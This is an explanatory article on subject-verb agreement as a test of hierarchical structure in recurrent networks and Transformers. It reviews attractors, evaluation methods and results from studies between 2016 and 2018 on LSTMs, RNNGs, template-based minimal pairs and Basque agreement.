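# Subject-verb agreement as a test of hierarchical structure in recurrent networks and Transformers

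## What is the agreement task, and why does it seem to test for hierarchy?

Subject-verb agreement is the rule that a verb takes singular or plural form according to the head noun of its subject, as in "the key is on the table" and "the keys are on the table". The rule still applies when other words separate the noun from the verb, as in "The keys to the cabinet are on the table". Since 2016 researchers have used such sentences to test whether neural networks that learn from text pick up the structure of sentences or only the order of words. *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg, 2016) introduced the test for recurrent networks, which read a sentence word by word. *The Importance of Being Recurrent for Modeling Hierarchical Structure* (Tran, Bisazza and Monz, 2018) applied it to a recurrent network and to a Transformer, the attention-based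 design behind virtually all current language models, and concluded that recurrence matters for modelling hierarchy. Later studies questioned that conclusion, and much of the argument concerns what an agreement score measures.

### Heads and attractors

In grammar, number is the distinction between singular and plural. English marks it on most nouns and, in the present tense, on third-person verbs ("the kid plays", "the kids play"). The subject of the cabinet sentence, "the keys to the cabinet", contains a plural noun, "keys", and a singular noun, "cabinet". "Keys" is the head, the noun that the rest of the phrase modifies and that gives the whole phrase its number. "To the cabinet" specifies which keys.

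The sentence divides first into a subject, "the keys to the cabinet", and a predicate, "are on the table". The subject then divides into "the keys" and the prepositional phrase "to the cabinet". Although "cabinet" is right next to the verb in the string of words, it is a level deeper than "keys" in the structure, inside a phrase that has no direct connection to the verb.

An attractor is a noun, like "cabinet", that stands between the head and the verb and has the opposite number from the head. The term comes from psycholinguistics, where it describes nouns that sometimes lead people to use the wrong verb form. An intervening noun with the same number as the head is not an attractor. Linzen and colleagues give the example "Alluvial soils carried in the floodwaters add nutrients to the floodplains", where "floodwaters" is plural like "soils".

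*On the proper role of linguistically-oriented deep net analysis in linguistic theorizing* (2021) presents agreement as a paradigmatic test of sensitivity to structure because it depends on c-command, a relation that holds between a subject and its verb. One phrase c-commands another, regardless of distance or word order, if neither contains the other and every larger phrase that contains the first also contains the second. The only larger unit that contains "the keys to the cabinet" is the sentence itself, which also contains the verb, so the subject c-commands the verb. "The cabinet" does not c-command the verb, because the prepositional phrase around it does not contain the verb.

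### The linear rule and the hierarchical rule

A network that has learned nothing about phrases could still choose many verbs correctly with a linear rule, which refers only to word order, such as "agree with the nearest noun before the verb". The hierarchical rule is "agree with the head of the subject". The table applies both rules to examples from Linzen and colleagues.

| Words before the verb | Nearest noun | Head | Linear rule gives | Hierarchical rule gives |
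|---|---|---|---|---|
| The key | key | key | is | is |
| Alluvial soils carried in the floodwaters | floodwaters | soils | add | add |
| The keys to the cabinet | cabinet | keys | is (wrong) | are |
| The roses in the vase by the chairs | chairs | roses | are | are |
| The landmarks that this article lists here | article | landmarks | is (wrong) | are |

The linear rule gets the sentence about the roses right despite the attractor "vase", because a second plural noun happens to follow. For this reason, Linzen and colleagues counted attractors only in sentences where all the intervening nouns had the same number. In the sentence about the landmarks, "article" is itself the subject of a verb, "lists", so a somewhat better rule, "agree with the most recent subject", fails there too.

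However, another linear rule, "agree with the first noun", gives the right answer in every row of the table. To rule it out, Linzen and colleagues built sentences that differ in a single function word: "The toys of the boy..." and "The toys that the boy...". In the first, the next verb agrees with "toys" and must be plural, but in the second, "that" begins a relative clause, so the next verb agrees with "boy" and must be singular. Both fragments have the same nouns in the same order, so no rule based on the nouns alone can get both right.

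Such cases are rare in ordinary text. According to *What can linguistics and deep learning contribute to each other?* (2018), 95% of the agreement dependencies in the Wikipedia corpus of Linzen and colleagues had no attractor, and only 0.25% had three or more. A model that always made the verb agree with the nearest noun would therefore score very well on a random sample. Linzen and Baroni (2020) conclude in *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning* that overall accuracy is weak evidence of whether a network can identify the head, which is why most studies report accuracy separately for sentences with one, two, three or four attractors.

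### Why linguists treat agreement as evidence for structure

The simplest statistical models of language, n-gram models, predict each word from the n − 1 words before it. A five-word window is just wide enough for "keys to the cabinet are". It is not wide enough for English in general, and the lecture notes *Generative Capacity and Natural Language* (2016) contain a short proof. Take the sentence "The mother of John is dead" and its plural counterpart, "The parents of John are dead". Now insert "the father of" before "John", once, twice, or k times:

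"The mother of the father of the father of John is dead."

Each insertion adds three words, and after k insertions the stretch from "mother" to "is", counting both, is 3k + 4 words long. An n-gram model can't use the noun to predict the verb once 3k + 4 exceeds n. A ten-word window is long enough for two insertions but not for three. English grammar sets no limit on k, so any fixed window is too short for some sentences.

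Distance alone does not require hierarchy. The same lecture notes give a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states, that handles this whole family of sentences. It takes one branch after "mother" and another after "parents", repeats the loop "the father of" as often as necessary, and ends at "is" or "are". It carries only one bit of information along the way and does not represent phrases.

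Nested sentences make the stronger case for hierarchy. In *Three Models for the Description of Language* (1956), the linguist Noam Chomsky considered sentences of the form "The man who said that S is arriving today", where S stands for any declarative sentence. If "man" becomes "men", "is" must become "are", however long S is. S can itself be a sentence of the same form, with its own subject and verb, so the subject-verb pairs are nested and the first subject's verb comes last. A machine that reads from left to right must therefore keep track of whether each subject is singular or plural until it reaches that subject's verb. For m subjects whose verbs have not yet appeared, there are 2^m combinations of singular and plural, so the machine needs at least 2^m states. Because m has no upper limit, no fixed number of states is enough.

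The construction is less unusual than it looks. The lecture notes quote a sentence about smoking rules that begins "The policies that the students I know object to most strenuously are...". It has three subjects in a row (policies, students, I), followed by their verbs in reverse order (know, object, are). Anyone choosing "are" has to return to "policies" after two clauses inside the subject.

Chomsky conceded that if sentences had a maximum length, a finite-state grammar of English would exist, though it would be too complex to be of much use. Sentences in a corpus are limited in length and mostly simple, so a network with limited memory and a few simple heuristics may do well on them. A network could therefore score highly without having learned the unbounded grammar that Chomsky had in mind.

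Agreement is one of several phenomena that linguists cite as evidence that syntax is hierarchical. In *Structures, Not Strings* (2015), Everaert, Huybregts and colleagues argue that syntactic rules refer to hierarchical position and never to linear order. For example, "The book I bought did not appeal to anybody" is grammatical, but "The book I did not buy appealed to anybody" is not. "Not" comes before "anybody" in both sentences but c-commands it only in the first. Agreement is more practical than such cases for testing machines because present-tense verbs are common and well-edited text already contains the correct form of each one.

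The argument is still used. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) illustrates it with a sentence whose subject is "The students enrolled in the program in the Department where my colleague teaches" and whose verb is "submit". "Program", "Department" and "colleague" are all closer to "submit" than "students" is, but they are more deeply embedded.

Neither recurrent networks nor Transformers have phrase structure built in, so a model that chooses verbs as the hierarchical rule requires may have learned some equivalent of that structure. Linzen and colleagues called success on the task "highly suggestive" of an ability to master hierarchical structure, and others soon interpreted it in a similar way. *Universal Transformers* (2018), which proposed a variant of the Transformer, used agreement as one of its tests and described success as a strong indicator that a model can approximate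 syntactic structure. This evidence is weaker if simpler rules would give the same answers, and the examples with the toys and the roses show how much that depends on the choice of sentences.

English agreement also has exceptions. Some dialects allow a plural verb with a collective noun such as "group". Linzen and colleagues note that Slovenian sometimes allows agreement with the nearest constituent, and that at least one linguist has argued that English occasionally does too. These exceptions are too rare to invalidate the test, but they mean that the "correct" answer in a corpus sometimes depends on usage.

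### What a recurrent network and a Transformer do with the sentence

The recurrent network in most of these studies is the LSTM (long short-term memory network). It keeps a hidden state, a single vector of numbers that represents everything read so far. It computes each new state from the current state and the next word, without access to earlier states. Linzen and Baroni describe this as a bottleneck. Gates learned during training control how much of the state each word changes.

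In the cabinet sentence, a recurrent network has to retain the fact that "keys" is plural through three updates, for "to", "the" and "cabinet", and the last of these introduces a singular noun. In another of Linzen and colleagues' examples, "The building on the far right that's quite old and run down", the network has to retain the number of "building" through ten updates before the verb "is". In general, information from d words back reaches the current state through d updates.

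*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer, which does not use the chain of states. Tran and colleagues call it a fully attentional network, or FAN. At each position, an operation called self-attention computes a score for every word so far, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the words' vectors. Several attention heads (unrelated to the head of a phrase) do this in parallel, each with its own weights, and the network stacks several such layers. A weighted average ignores word order, which even the linear rule requires, so the network also adds a code for position to each word's vector.

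The two designs thus differ in path length, the number of steps a signal takes between two positions. According to Vaswani and colleagues, the maximum path length grows in proportion to the number of words n in a recurrent layer (O(n)) but stays constant in self-attention (O(1)). They argue that shorter paths make long-range dependencies easier to learn. If so, a Transformer should do better at agreement, especially when the subject and verb are far apart.

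Tran and colleagues suggested a reason to expect the reverse. An LSTM has to compress the whole history into one vector before each prediction, which may push it to learn the structure of its input better.

Both arguments are plausible, but neither settles the question in advance. The Transformer has equally short paths to "keys" and "cabinet", so it still has to learn which noun to weight. The LSTM's compressed state could just as well hold the number of the last noun as the number of the head.

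### Two ways to score a model

Linzen and colleagues used two main versions of the test, and Tran and colleagues adopted both. In number prediction, the researchers train the network on the task itself. The network receives the words before a verb, such as "The keys to the cabinet", and predicts whether the verb will be singular or plural. Training examples are easy to collect because a program can search a corpus for present-tense verbs and record the number of each, without anyone having to mark the subjects.

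The other version uses a language model, a network that has learned only to predict words from their context. The researchers feed it the same words and compare the probabilities that it assigns to the two forms of the verb. If W stands for the words "The keys to the cabinet", the model passes when

P(are | W) > P(is | W).

The score depends only on which of the two probabilities is higher, so a model can pass even if it gives a much higher probability to some other word, such as "were".

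Linzen and Baroni point out that the two versions test different things. Number prediction tests whether an architecture can learn agreement at all when given explicit instruction, while the language-model version tests whether raw text contains enough signal for it to learn the rule without that help. A network may do well on the first and badly on the second, so comparing scores across studies is unsafe without checking which version each used.

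Each version has a different weakness. In the language-model version, the two candidates are forms of the original sentence's verb, whose meaning can reveal the subject. In "People from the capital often eat pizza", only the people could plausibly be eating, so a model that associates "people" with "eat" can choose correctly without using grammar. Number prediction avoids this by withholding the verb, but it doesn't separate the ability to find the subject from the ability to tell whether it is singular. Linzen and colleagues found that their network made an error on "5 paragraphs is pretty lengthy for a 62 kilobyte article", where the only difficulty was telling whether the subject is singular.

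Scores also need a baseline. Random guessing gives 50% accuracy, but 68% of the subjects in the Wikipedia corpus of Linzen and colleagues were singular, so always answering "singular" would give 68%. On sentences with attractors, accuracy clearly below 50% suggests that the attractors are misleading the model.

Later work used minimal pairs to extend the probability comparison to many other constructions. A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in one respect, one grammatical and one not. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, reports that asking modern language models directly whether a sentence is grammatical has proved unreliable and may underestimate the models' grammatical competence, because the answer also depends on interpreting the word "grammatical".

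### Two meanings of "probe"

All these tests are behavioural, meaning that they measure a model's output for a given input. Linzen and colleagues meant tests of this kind when they wrote that they "probe" the grammatical competence of the LSTM. But in much of the later literature, a probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the internal states of an already trained model.

To build such a probe for agreement, a researcher runs many sentences through the model, records its state at a chosen point, for example after the last word before the verb, and labels each state with the subject's number, singular or plural. The classifier then learns to predict the label from the state. If it succeeds on new sentences, the state contains information about the subject's number.

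A classifier's success does not show that the model uses that information. Linzen and Baroni cite a study by McCoy and colleagues of networks that turned statements into questions. A network could do this by moving the main clause's auxiliary verb, which is correct, or by moving whichever auxiliary came first. The classifiers recovered both auxiliaries from the internal states with high accuracy, regardless of which one the network's behaviour relied on. Millière adds that a powerful classifier may learn the distinction from its own training examples even if the model never encoded it. One safeguard is to train the same classifier on shuffled labels. If it does nearly as well on those, its success on the real labels is only weak evidence that the model encoded the distinction.

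A behavioural score, by contrast, shows that the model gave "are" a higher probability than "is", but not how it arrived at those probabilities. To connect behavioural evidence with evidence about the model's internal state, researchers have to change that state and check whether the choice of verb changes with it.

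## Can a recurrent network learn agreement from text alone?

In 2016 Linzen and colleagues concluded that an LSTM could not learn agreement from ordinary text alone. Their network learned it well when they trained it to predict whether each verb was singular or plural, but badly when they trained it only to predict the next word. In 2018 two other groups trained LSTM language models that made far fewer errors on the same test sentences. Later that year an LSTM again scored close to chance, this time on a new set of sentences built from templates.

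### Training on the number of the verb

The 2016 study used about 1.35 million Wikipedia sentences, all shorter than 50 words, with one present-tense verb to predict in each. About 121,500 of them (9%) were used for training, and another 1% to check progress during training. The other 1.21 million formed the test set, which had to be large because the most informative constructions are rare.

The network was small, with 50 numbers in each word vector and 50 units in its hidden state. After it processed the last word before the verb, a classifier used the hidden state to predict whether the verb was singular or plural. The network had no access to spelling, so it could not use the plural "-s" and had to learn each word's number from the training examples. Rare words were an exception. Linzen and colleagues replaced every word outside the 10,000 most frequent with a part-of-speech tag that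 included its number, which gave the network the number of about 7% of the subjects. They trained the network 20 times from different random starting points and averaged the results.

The network made the wrong prediction for 0.83% of the test sentences. To find out how much of this success depended on more than the nouns, Linzen and colleagues also trained two LSTMs on the nouns alone, in their original order, so that "The keys to the cabinet" became "keys cabinet". These noun-only baselines still got about 95% of the verbs right over the whole test set. The error rate was 4.2% for the one that received only common nouns and 4.5% for the one that also received pronouns and proper nouns.

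The full network's advantage was much larger on sentences with attractors. The table gives the network's error rates, grouped by the last noun between the subject and the verb.

| Last noun between subject and verb | Error, singular subjects | Error, plural subjects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| Same number as the subject | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Attractor | 6.5% | 5.4% |

When the last intervening noun was an attractor, the noun-only baselines had error rates of 46.4% (common nouns) and 40% (all nouns). A rule that matched the verb to the nearest noun would get all of these sentences wrong. The full network must therefore have used other words, such as prepositions and verbs, to select the right noun.

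Additional attractors gradually raised the network's error rate, to 17.6% with four attractors, compared with as much as 84% for the noun-only baselines. In sentences with no intervening nouns, the error rate hardly changed as the gap between subject and verb grew to 15 words, although gaps of ten words or more are rare in the corpus. The network's main difficulty was therefore competition from other nouns rather than retaining the subject's number over many updates.

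Relative clauses caused more errors than other modifiers. In sentences with exactly one attractor and no other intervening noun, the error rate was 3.2% without a relative clause, 9.9% with one that began with a word such as "that" ("The landmarks that this article lists here are..."), and 25% with one that had no such word ("The landmarks this article lists here are..."). The two examples have the same structure, so the network evidently relied on "that" to detect the start of the clause.

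The hand-made fragments about toys and boys gave a similar result. The network was right on all 40 fragments of the type "The toys of the boy" and on 37 of the 40 of the type "The toys that the boy". No rule based on nouns alone could achieve this. But the network failed on a longer fragment, "The houses that the man from the office across the street". The next verb has to agree with "man", and the network correctly predicted a singular verb just after that word, but it had switched to plural by the end of the fragment.

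Linzen and colleagues also examined 200 of the sentences that most of the 20 trained networks got wrong. Many were plain cases of attraction, but some errors followed no simple rule about nouns. The networks predicted a singular verb for "Conservation refugees live in a world colored in shades of gray", even though "refugees" is both the head and the nearest noun. They predicted a plural verb for "The ship that the player drives has a very high speed", which has no plural noun before the verb, possibly because "drives" can also be a plural noun.

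A simple recurrent network, an older design without gates, made about twice as many errors as the LSTM whatever the number of attractors, so gates helped but were not essential. An LSTM trained only on sentences with at least one intervening noun made errors on 3.0% of sentences with one attractor, compared with 4.1% after standard training. Part of the difficulty was therefore that ordinary text seldom contains hard cases.

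### Less direct training

Number prediction helps the network a great deal, because it shows where the verb belongs and the network has to predict only the verb's number. Linzen and colleagues compared it with three other training objectives.

| Objective | What the network receives | What it learns to output | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number prediction | The words before the verb | Singular or plural | 0.83% |
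| Verb inflection | The same words and the singular form of the verb | Singular or plural | 0.8% |
| Grammaticality judgement | A complete sentence | Grammatical or ungrammatical | 2.5% |
| Language modelling | The words so far | The next word | 6.78% |

Knowing the verb helped only slightly. For the grammaticality objective, the researchers switched the verb to the wrong form in half of the training sentences and told the network which sentences were ungrammatical, but not where the error was. Even with this indirect signal, the network's error rate was well below that of the noun-only baselines.

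The language model's overall error rate was eight times that of the number-prediction network. It was also higher than those of the noun-only baselines, although they were trained directly on number. With one attractor, the language model's error rate was 32.6%, and in the hardest cases it did worse than chance.

An obvious objection was that the language model had only 50 units with which to spread probability over 10,000 words, a much harder task than choosing between two options. Linzen and colleagues therefore tested one of the best language models of the time, a two-layer LSTM that Google researchers had trained on a billion-word corpus. It had 8,192 units per layer and 1.04 billion parameters. Because each sentence took about five seconds to process, they used a random sample of 500 sentences for each number of attractors.

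The Google model had an error rate of 28.5% on sentences with one attractor, not much better than the small model's 32.6%. With four attractors, it did worse than always choosing the singular. It was trained on several hundred times as much text as the number-prediction network, so a shortage of data seemed an unlikely explanation. Linzen and colleagues concluded that predicting words is not enough to learn agreement and that language models also need more direct grammatical training. They added that this makes such networks less plausible as models of how children learn language, since children get no labels for number.

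The argument was reasonable, but it rested on two language models. Linzen and colleagues had trained the small one only once, because it was slow to train, and they had no control over the training of the large one. A better-trained LSTM might still learn agreement from the same text.

### Better-trained language models

Kuncoro, Dyer and colleagues (2018) tested this possibility in *LSTMs Can Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies Well, But Modeling Structure Makes Them Better*. They trained LSTM language models of four sizes on the corpus of Linzen and colleagues, keeping the same split between training and test sentences. They searched systematically for good values of settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the network. The table gives percentage error rates by number of attractors. The first row comes from the 2016 study, and its values are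 approximate because Kuncoro and colleagues read them off a chart.

| Language model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 LSTM, 50 units | 32.6 | about 50 | about 65 | about 70 |
| New LSTM, 50 units | 8.0 | 15.7 | 26.1 | 34.7 |
| New LSTM, 150 units | 4.5 | 9.0 | 14.3 | 17.6 |
| New LSTM, 250 units | 3.3 | 5.9 | 9.7 | 13.9 |
| New LSTM, 350 units | 3.0 | 5.7 | 9.7 | 13.8 |
| Google model, tested again | 8.0 | 14.0 | 21.8 | 20.0 |
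| Character-based LSTM | 5.5 | 11.8 | 20.4 | 27.8 |

The best of these language models had an error rate of 3.0% with one attractor and 13.8% with four, compared with 4.1% and 17.6% for the 50-unit network that Linzen and colleagues had trained directly to predict number. The language model learned from only about 3.2 million words of text.

Kuncoro and colleagues attribute the improvement to capacity, meaning the number of units, but most of the improvement on sentences with one attractor must have come from the training. At 50 units, the same size as in 2016, the error rate on these sentences had already fallen from 32.6% to 8.0%, and going from 50 to 350 units removed only another 5 percentage points. Capacity mattered more with several attractors. With four, better training reduced the error rate from about 70% to 34.7%, and the additional units reduced it to 13.8%.

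The Google model also did much better in the new test, with an error rate of 8.0% instead of 28.5% on sentences with one attractor. The reason for the difference is unclear, since both groups used the same pretrained model and samples of 500 sentences. The Google model still did worse than an LSTM with 350 units, and Kuncoro and colleagues suspect a mismatch between its training text and the test sentences. Jia (2019) notes in a reading-group post about the paper that the model was trained mostly on news, while the test sentences came from Wikipedia.

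The character-based LSTM read text letter by letter, which gave it access to the plural "-s" but put many more steps between subject and verb. With no attractors, it did as well as the best word-based model (error rates of 1.2% and 1.3%), but with four attractors its error rate was twice that of the word-based model.

Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018), including Linzen, had meanwhile reached the same conclusion independently in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*. Their LSTM had two layers of 650 units and learned from a 90-million-word sample of Wikipedia. The researchers excluded any of the 2016 test sentences that also occurred in their training text. On the rest, the LSTM made far fewer errors than the Google model had in the original study, and it came close to the network trained directly on number. They credited careful tuning, but left open which differences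 in training mattered most.

The result from Gulordava and colleagues is also better evidence on whether a recurrent network can learn agreement from text alone. Kuncoro and colleagues had kept the 2016 treatment of rare words, so their models received some tags that marked nouns as singular or plural. Gulordava and colleagues gave their model a vocabulary of 50,000 words and replaced all words outside it with the same uninformative symbol.

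### Meaning or structure?

These better scores still did not show whether the LSTMs relied on grammar or on meaning. In the sentence about people who eat pizza, for example, a model can rely on meaning.

Bernardy and Lappin (2017), in *Using Deep Neural Networks to Learn Syntactic Agreement*, had already found evidence that the choice of words matters. They trained networks directly on verb number, using about 24 million examples, and varied the size of the vocabulary. In one version they kept only the 100 most common words and replaced every other word with a part-of-speech tag, which included number for nouns and verbs. They expected this to help because it removed irrelevant differences in meaning and exposed the grammatical pattern.

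It had the opposite effect, lowering accuracy in both of the designs they tested this way, an LSTM and a convolutional network, which combines neighbouring words in fixed windows over several layers. Raising the vocabulary from 10,000 to 100,000 words improved the LSTM further. Bernardy and Lappin proposed that networks learn syntactic patterns from how individual words are distributed in text rather than from abstract categories. They also considered the simpler explanation that a larger vocabulary provides more clues from meaning.

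The LSTM and the gated recurrent unit, a related recurrent design, did about equally well, and both did clearly better than the convolutional network. Accuracy improved with more units up to about 450. It also rose considerably when the share of the corpus used for training increased from 10% to 50%, but not beyond that. Additional layers made little difference.

Bernardy and Lappin also trained a language model and scored it in two ways. The first compared the total probability of all verbs in the correct number with the total probability of all verbs in the wrong number:

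Σ P(correct-number verbs | preceding words) > Σ P(wrong-number verbs | preceding words).

The second compared only the two forms of the verb that actually occurred in the text, as Linzen and colleagues had done. The model did only about as well as the small language model of 2016 by the first method, but by the second it did far better, and also beat the published results of the Google model. These results are not good evidence about learning from text alone, because the model used the 100-word vocabulary with tags for everything else. Bernardy and Lappin acknowledge that this introduced an element of supervision.

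Gulordava and colleagues tested grammar separately from meaning by using nonce sentences, which are grammatical but meaningless, like Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", the source of the idea. They started with real sentences in which at least three words separated the two words that had to agree. These came from treebanks, which are collections of text annotated with grammatical structure. To make nine versions of each sentence, they replaced every content word with a random word of the same category and inflection but kept function words such as "the" and "for". For example, "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" became "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds". The model passes if it gives "finds" a higher probability than "find".

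The test covered Italian, English, Hebrew and Russian, and included other kinds of number agreement, such as agreement between adjectives and nouns. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the five models that predicted text best. The short-window LSTM could use only five words at a time, and the frequency baseline always chose the word form that was more common in the training text.

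| Language | Original sentences | LSTM, original | LSTM, nonce | Short-window LSTM, nonce | Frequency baseline, nonce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 119 | 92.1 | 85.5 | 78.0 | 54.1 |
| English | 41 | 81.0 | 74.1 | 58.2 | 42.5 |
| Hebrew | 373 | 94.7 | 80.8 | 77.5 | 63.1 |
| Russian | 442 | 96.1 | 88.8 | 85.7 | 54.0 |

The LSTM was less accurate on nonce sentences, where meaning could not guide it, but it stayed well above the frequency baseline in every language. Italian speakers recruited online also did worse on nonce sentences. They chose the right form in 94.5% of the original sentences and 88.4% of the nonce ones, only 2 to 3 points better than the LSTM in each case. Both people and the LSTM made more errors when sentences had more attractors. Gulordava and colleagues tentatively concluded that LSTMs trained on raw text can build abstract grammatical representations.

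Two details weaken that conclusion. In Hebrew and Russian, the LSTM was only about 3 points more accurate on nonce sentences than the version with a five-word window, so most of its success there did not require long-distance information. The English average also combines two constructions with opposite results. When a clause separated the subject from the verb, accuracy fell from 89.6% on original sentences to 68.7% on nonce ones. For pairs of verbs joined by "and" or "or", it rose from 67.5% to 82.5%. Gulordava and colleagues attribute the low accuracy on the original pairs to ambiguous sentences such as "if you have any questions or need", where the noun "needs" would also fit. Replacing the words tended to remove the ambiguity.

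In English subject-verb agreement, the LSTM lost about 21 points when meaning no longer helped, although the sample of 41 sentences is small. The corresponding Italian figures were 93.3% and 92.5%. Gulordava and colleagues suggest that English is harder because its words have fewer grammatical endings and more often belong to more than one part of speech. If so, most of these studies may underestimate what an LSTM can learn, because they use English.

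### Networks that build phrases

Kuncoro and colleagues tested whether a network with phrases built in learns agreement better than a plain LSTM trained on text. They used recurrent neural network grammars (RNNGs), which generate a sentence together with its phrase structure.

An RNNG keeps a stack, a list in which it adds and removes items at one end. To produce "The flowers in the vase are blooming", it opens a sentence and a noun phrase, adds words and smaller phrases one at a time, and closes each phrase when it is complete. When it closes a phrase, it removes the parts from the stack, combines their vectors into one and puts the result back. By the time it has to choose between "are" and "is", the stack holds only the open sentence, the finished phrase "the flowers in the vase" and an open verb phrase, so "vase" is no longer a separate item that could compete with "flowers".

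Kuncoro and colleagues trained each version ten times and compared the average error rates with those of the best plain LSTM.

| Attractors | Plain LSTM | RNNG |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.8% | 5.5% |
| 3 | 9.6% | 7.8% |
| 4 | 14.1% | 8.9% |

The RNNG did slightly worse than the LSTM on sentences with no attractors or only one, perhaps because the steps that open and close phrases come between subject and verb.

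The advantage could have come from the extra information in the trees rather than from how the network used them. To check, the researchers trained an ordinary LSTM on the same trees, written out as sequences of words and labelled brackets. On sentences with several attractors, it did no better than the LSTM trained without trees. At the verb in the example about the flowers, this LSTM has read fifteen symbols, while the RNNG has three items on its stack. The improvement came from the operation that combines a finished phrase into one vector. The order of construction also mattered. With four attractors, the version that opened each phrase before completing any of its parts had an error rate of 8.9%, compared with 9.9% for the version that completed the first part before opening the phrase and 9.7% for the version that completed every part first.

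The comparison had one possible flaw. The trees came from a separate parser, a program that assigns phrase structure to sentences, and this parser was given the whole sentence, including the correct verb. Jia points out that the tree for the words before the verb might have leaked information about the answer. Kuncoro and colleagues therefore had the RNNG construct its own tree from those words. Its error rate with four attractors fell to 7.1%, from 9.4% for the same network with the parser's trees, so a leak does not explain the advantage. The RNNG still needed trees for training, however, so it did not learn from text alone.

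These results complicated the relation between agreement and perplexity, the usual measure of how poorly a language model predicts text. For a text of N words,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁)),

so a perplexity of 50 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely words. Gulordava and colleagues had trained 68 LSTMs per language and found that those with lower perplexity were more accurate on agreement, with correlations from −0.55 in Hebrew to −0.78 in English. Kuncoro and colleagues found that the plain LSTM had a lower perplexity than the RNNG, 72.6 against 77.9, even though it made more agreement errors in the hard cases. The two findings are compatible. Among networks of one design, those that predict text better also tend to handle agreement better, but this need not hold between designs.

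### Sentences built from templates

Corpus sentences are realistic, but few are hard, and researchers cannot control what else differs between them. Marvin and Linzen (2018), in *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, instead used templates to generate about 350,000 minimal pairs for agreement and two other grammatical phenomena. An agreement template might specify a noun such as "farmer" or "pilot", followed by a phrase such as "near the parents" and a verb such as "smiles". A program generated every combination, with each noun in the singular and the plural. The templates excluded implausible combinations such as "the apple laughs", so the sentences made sense, but their meaning gave little help in choosing the verb form.

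The LSTM had the same size, settings and training text as the one used by Gulordava and colleagues. A second LSTM also learned to assign each word a supertag, a detailed label that specifies how the word combines with its neighbours. Each LSTM passed an item if it gave the whole grammatical sentence a higher probability than the ungrammatical one. People recruited online chose the more acceptable sentence in each pair. The table gives accuracy in per cent, where 50 is chance.

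| Construction | Example | LSTM | LSTM with supertags | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | The author laughs | 94 | 100 | 96 |
| Second clause | The bankers knew the officer smiles | 99 | 93 | 93 |
| Distant second verb | The manager writes in a journal every day and likes... | 61 | 81 | 82 |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The farmer near the parents smiles | 57 | 69 | 85 |
| Across a subject relative clause | The officers that love the skater smile | 56 | 74 | 88 |
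| Across an object relative clause | The farmer that the parents love swims | 50 | 57 | 85 |
| The same without "that" | The farmer the parents love swims | 52 | 52 | 82 |
| Inside an object relative clause | The farmer that the parents love swims (scored on "love") | 84 | 89 | 78 |

The LSTM did well whenever the subject was next to its verb, but scored close to chance in most other cases. Training it with grammatical supertags helped, but not enough to reach human accuracy across relative clauses. People scored lower than the LSTM on only two constructions, the second clause (93% against 99%) and the inside of the object relative clause (78% against 84%), where they seem to have confused the two subjects.

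The results for object relative clauses with "that" show what kind of errors the LSTM made. The table below compares its accuracy with the scores two crude rules would get. The hierarchical rule would score 100 in every row.

| Example | LSTM | People | Agree with the nearest noun | Always singular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The author that the minister likes laughs | 83 | 96 | 100 | 100 |
| The author that the ministers like laughs | 51 | 90 | 0 | 100 |
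| The authors that the minister likes laugh | 18 | 77 | 0 | 0 |
| The authors that the ministers like laugh | 50 | 80 | 100 | 0 |

A model that followed each of the crude rules half of the time would score 100, 50, 0 and 50, close to the LSTM's pattern. Marvin and Linzen likewise describe a mixture of attraction errors and a general preference for singular verbs. That preference explains why the LSTM scored only 50% in the last row, where both nouns are plural, so there is no attractor.

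Surprisingly, the same kind of network did well on Wikipedia sentences. Marvin and Linzen suggest that their own sentences are syntactically harder than those of Gulordava and colleagues. This can't be the whole explanation, because the LSTM scored only 57% on agreement across a prepositional phrase, the simple construction in "The keys to the cabinet".

The choice of verbs is another likely cause. The templates used a short list of verbs, such as "laugh", "swim" and "smile", that seldom appear in the present tense in an encyclopedia. Even in simple sentences such as "The author laughs", the LSTM's accuracy ranged from 100% for "is" and "are" to 60% for "swims". Marvin and Linzen point out that this would not happen if its grammatical knowledge were fully abstract. *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (2021) later extended the method to many more verbs. It found that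 language models still made errors with verbs that were improbable in the context, but were very likely to produce a correctly inflected verb when the test did not fix which verb to use. Scores on a few fixed verbs can thus underestimate how grammatical a model's own sentences are. If those verbs are common, the scores can also overestimate how general the model's knowledge is.

### A harder language

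Almost all of this evidence came from languages where a verb agrees with at most one noun phrase. Ravfogel, Tyers and Goldberg (2018), in *Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?*, studied Basque, where a verb agrees with up to three: roughly, the subject, the direct object and the indirect object. In the Basque sentence for "The cashiers gave the books to the customer", the auxiliary verb "dizkiote" marks the cashiers and the books as plural and the customer as singular. Word order is fairly free, and suffixes on the nouns show their roles, but the common suffix "-ak" is ambiguous. It marks either a singular subject of a transitive verb or a plural noun in the absolutive case, which Basque uses for direct objects and the subjects of intransitive verbs.

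The researchers trained an LSTM directly on number, as in the first experiment of 2016. It had 150 units and read each sentence in both directions, because a noun may come after its verb. For each of the three roles, it predicted singular, plural or absent. Accuracy was 87.1% for subjects of transitive verbs (the ergative case), 93.8% for the absolutive and 98.0% for indirect objects. The last figure overstates the network's performance, because only about 3.5% of sentences have an indirect object, and the network recovered just 54.9% of them. The comparable English network was right on more than 99% of ordinary sentences.

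Some of this difference comes from the task. Basque speakers often omit the subject because the verb already indicates it, and 55% of the sentences with a plural ergative verb contained no noun with the matching suffix. In such cases, it may be impossible to recover the number from the remaining words. On sentences with a single verb and no ambiguous "-ak", accuracy for the ergative rose to 92.6%, still well below the English figure.

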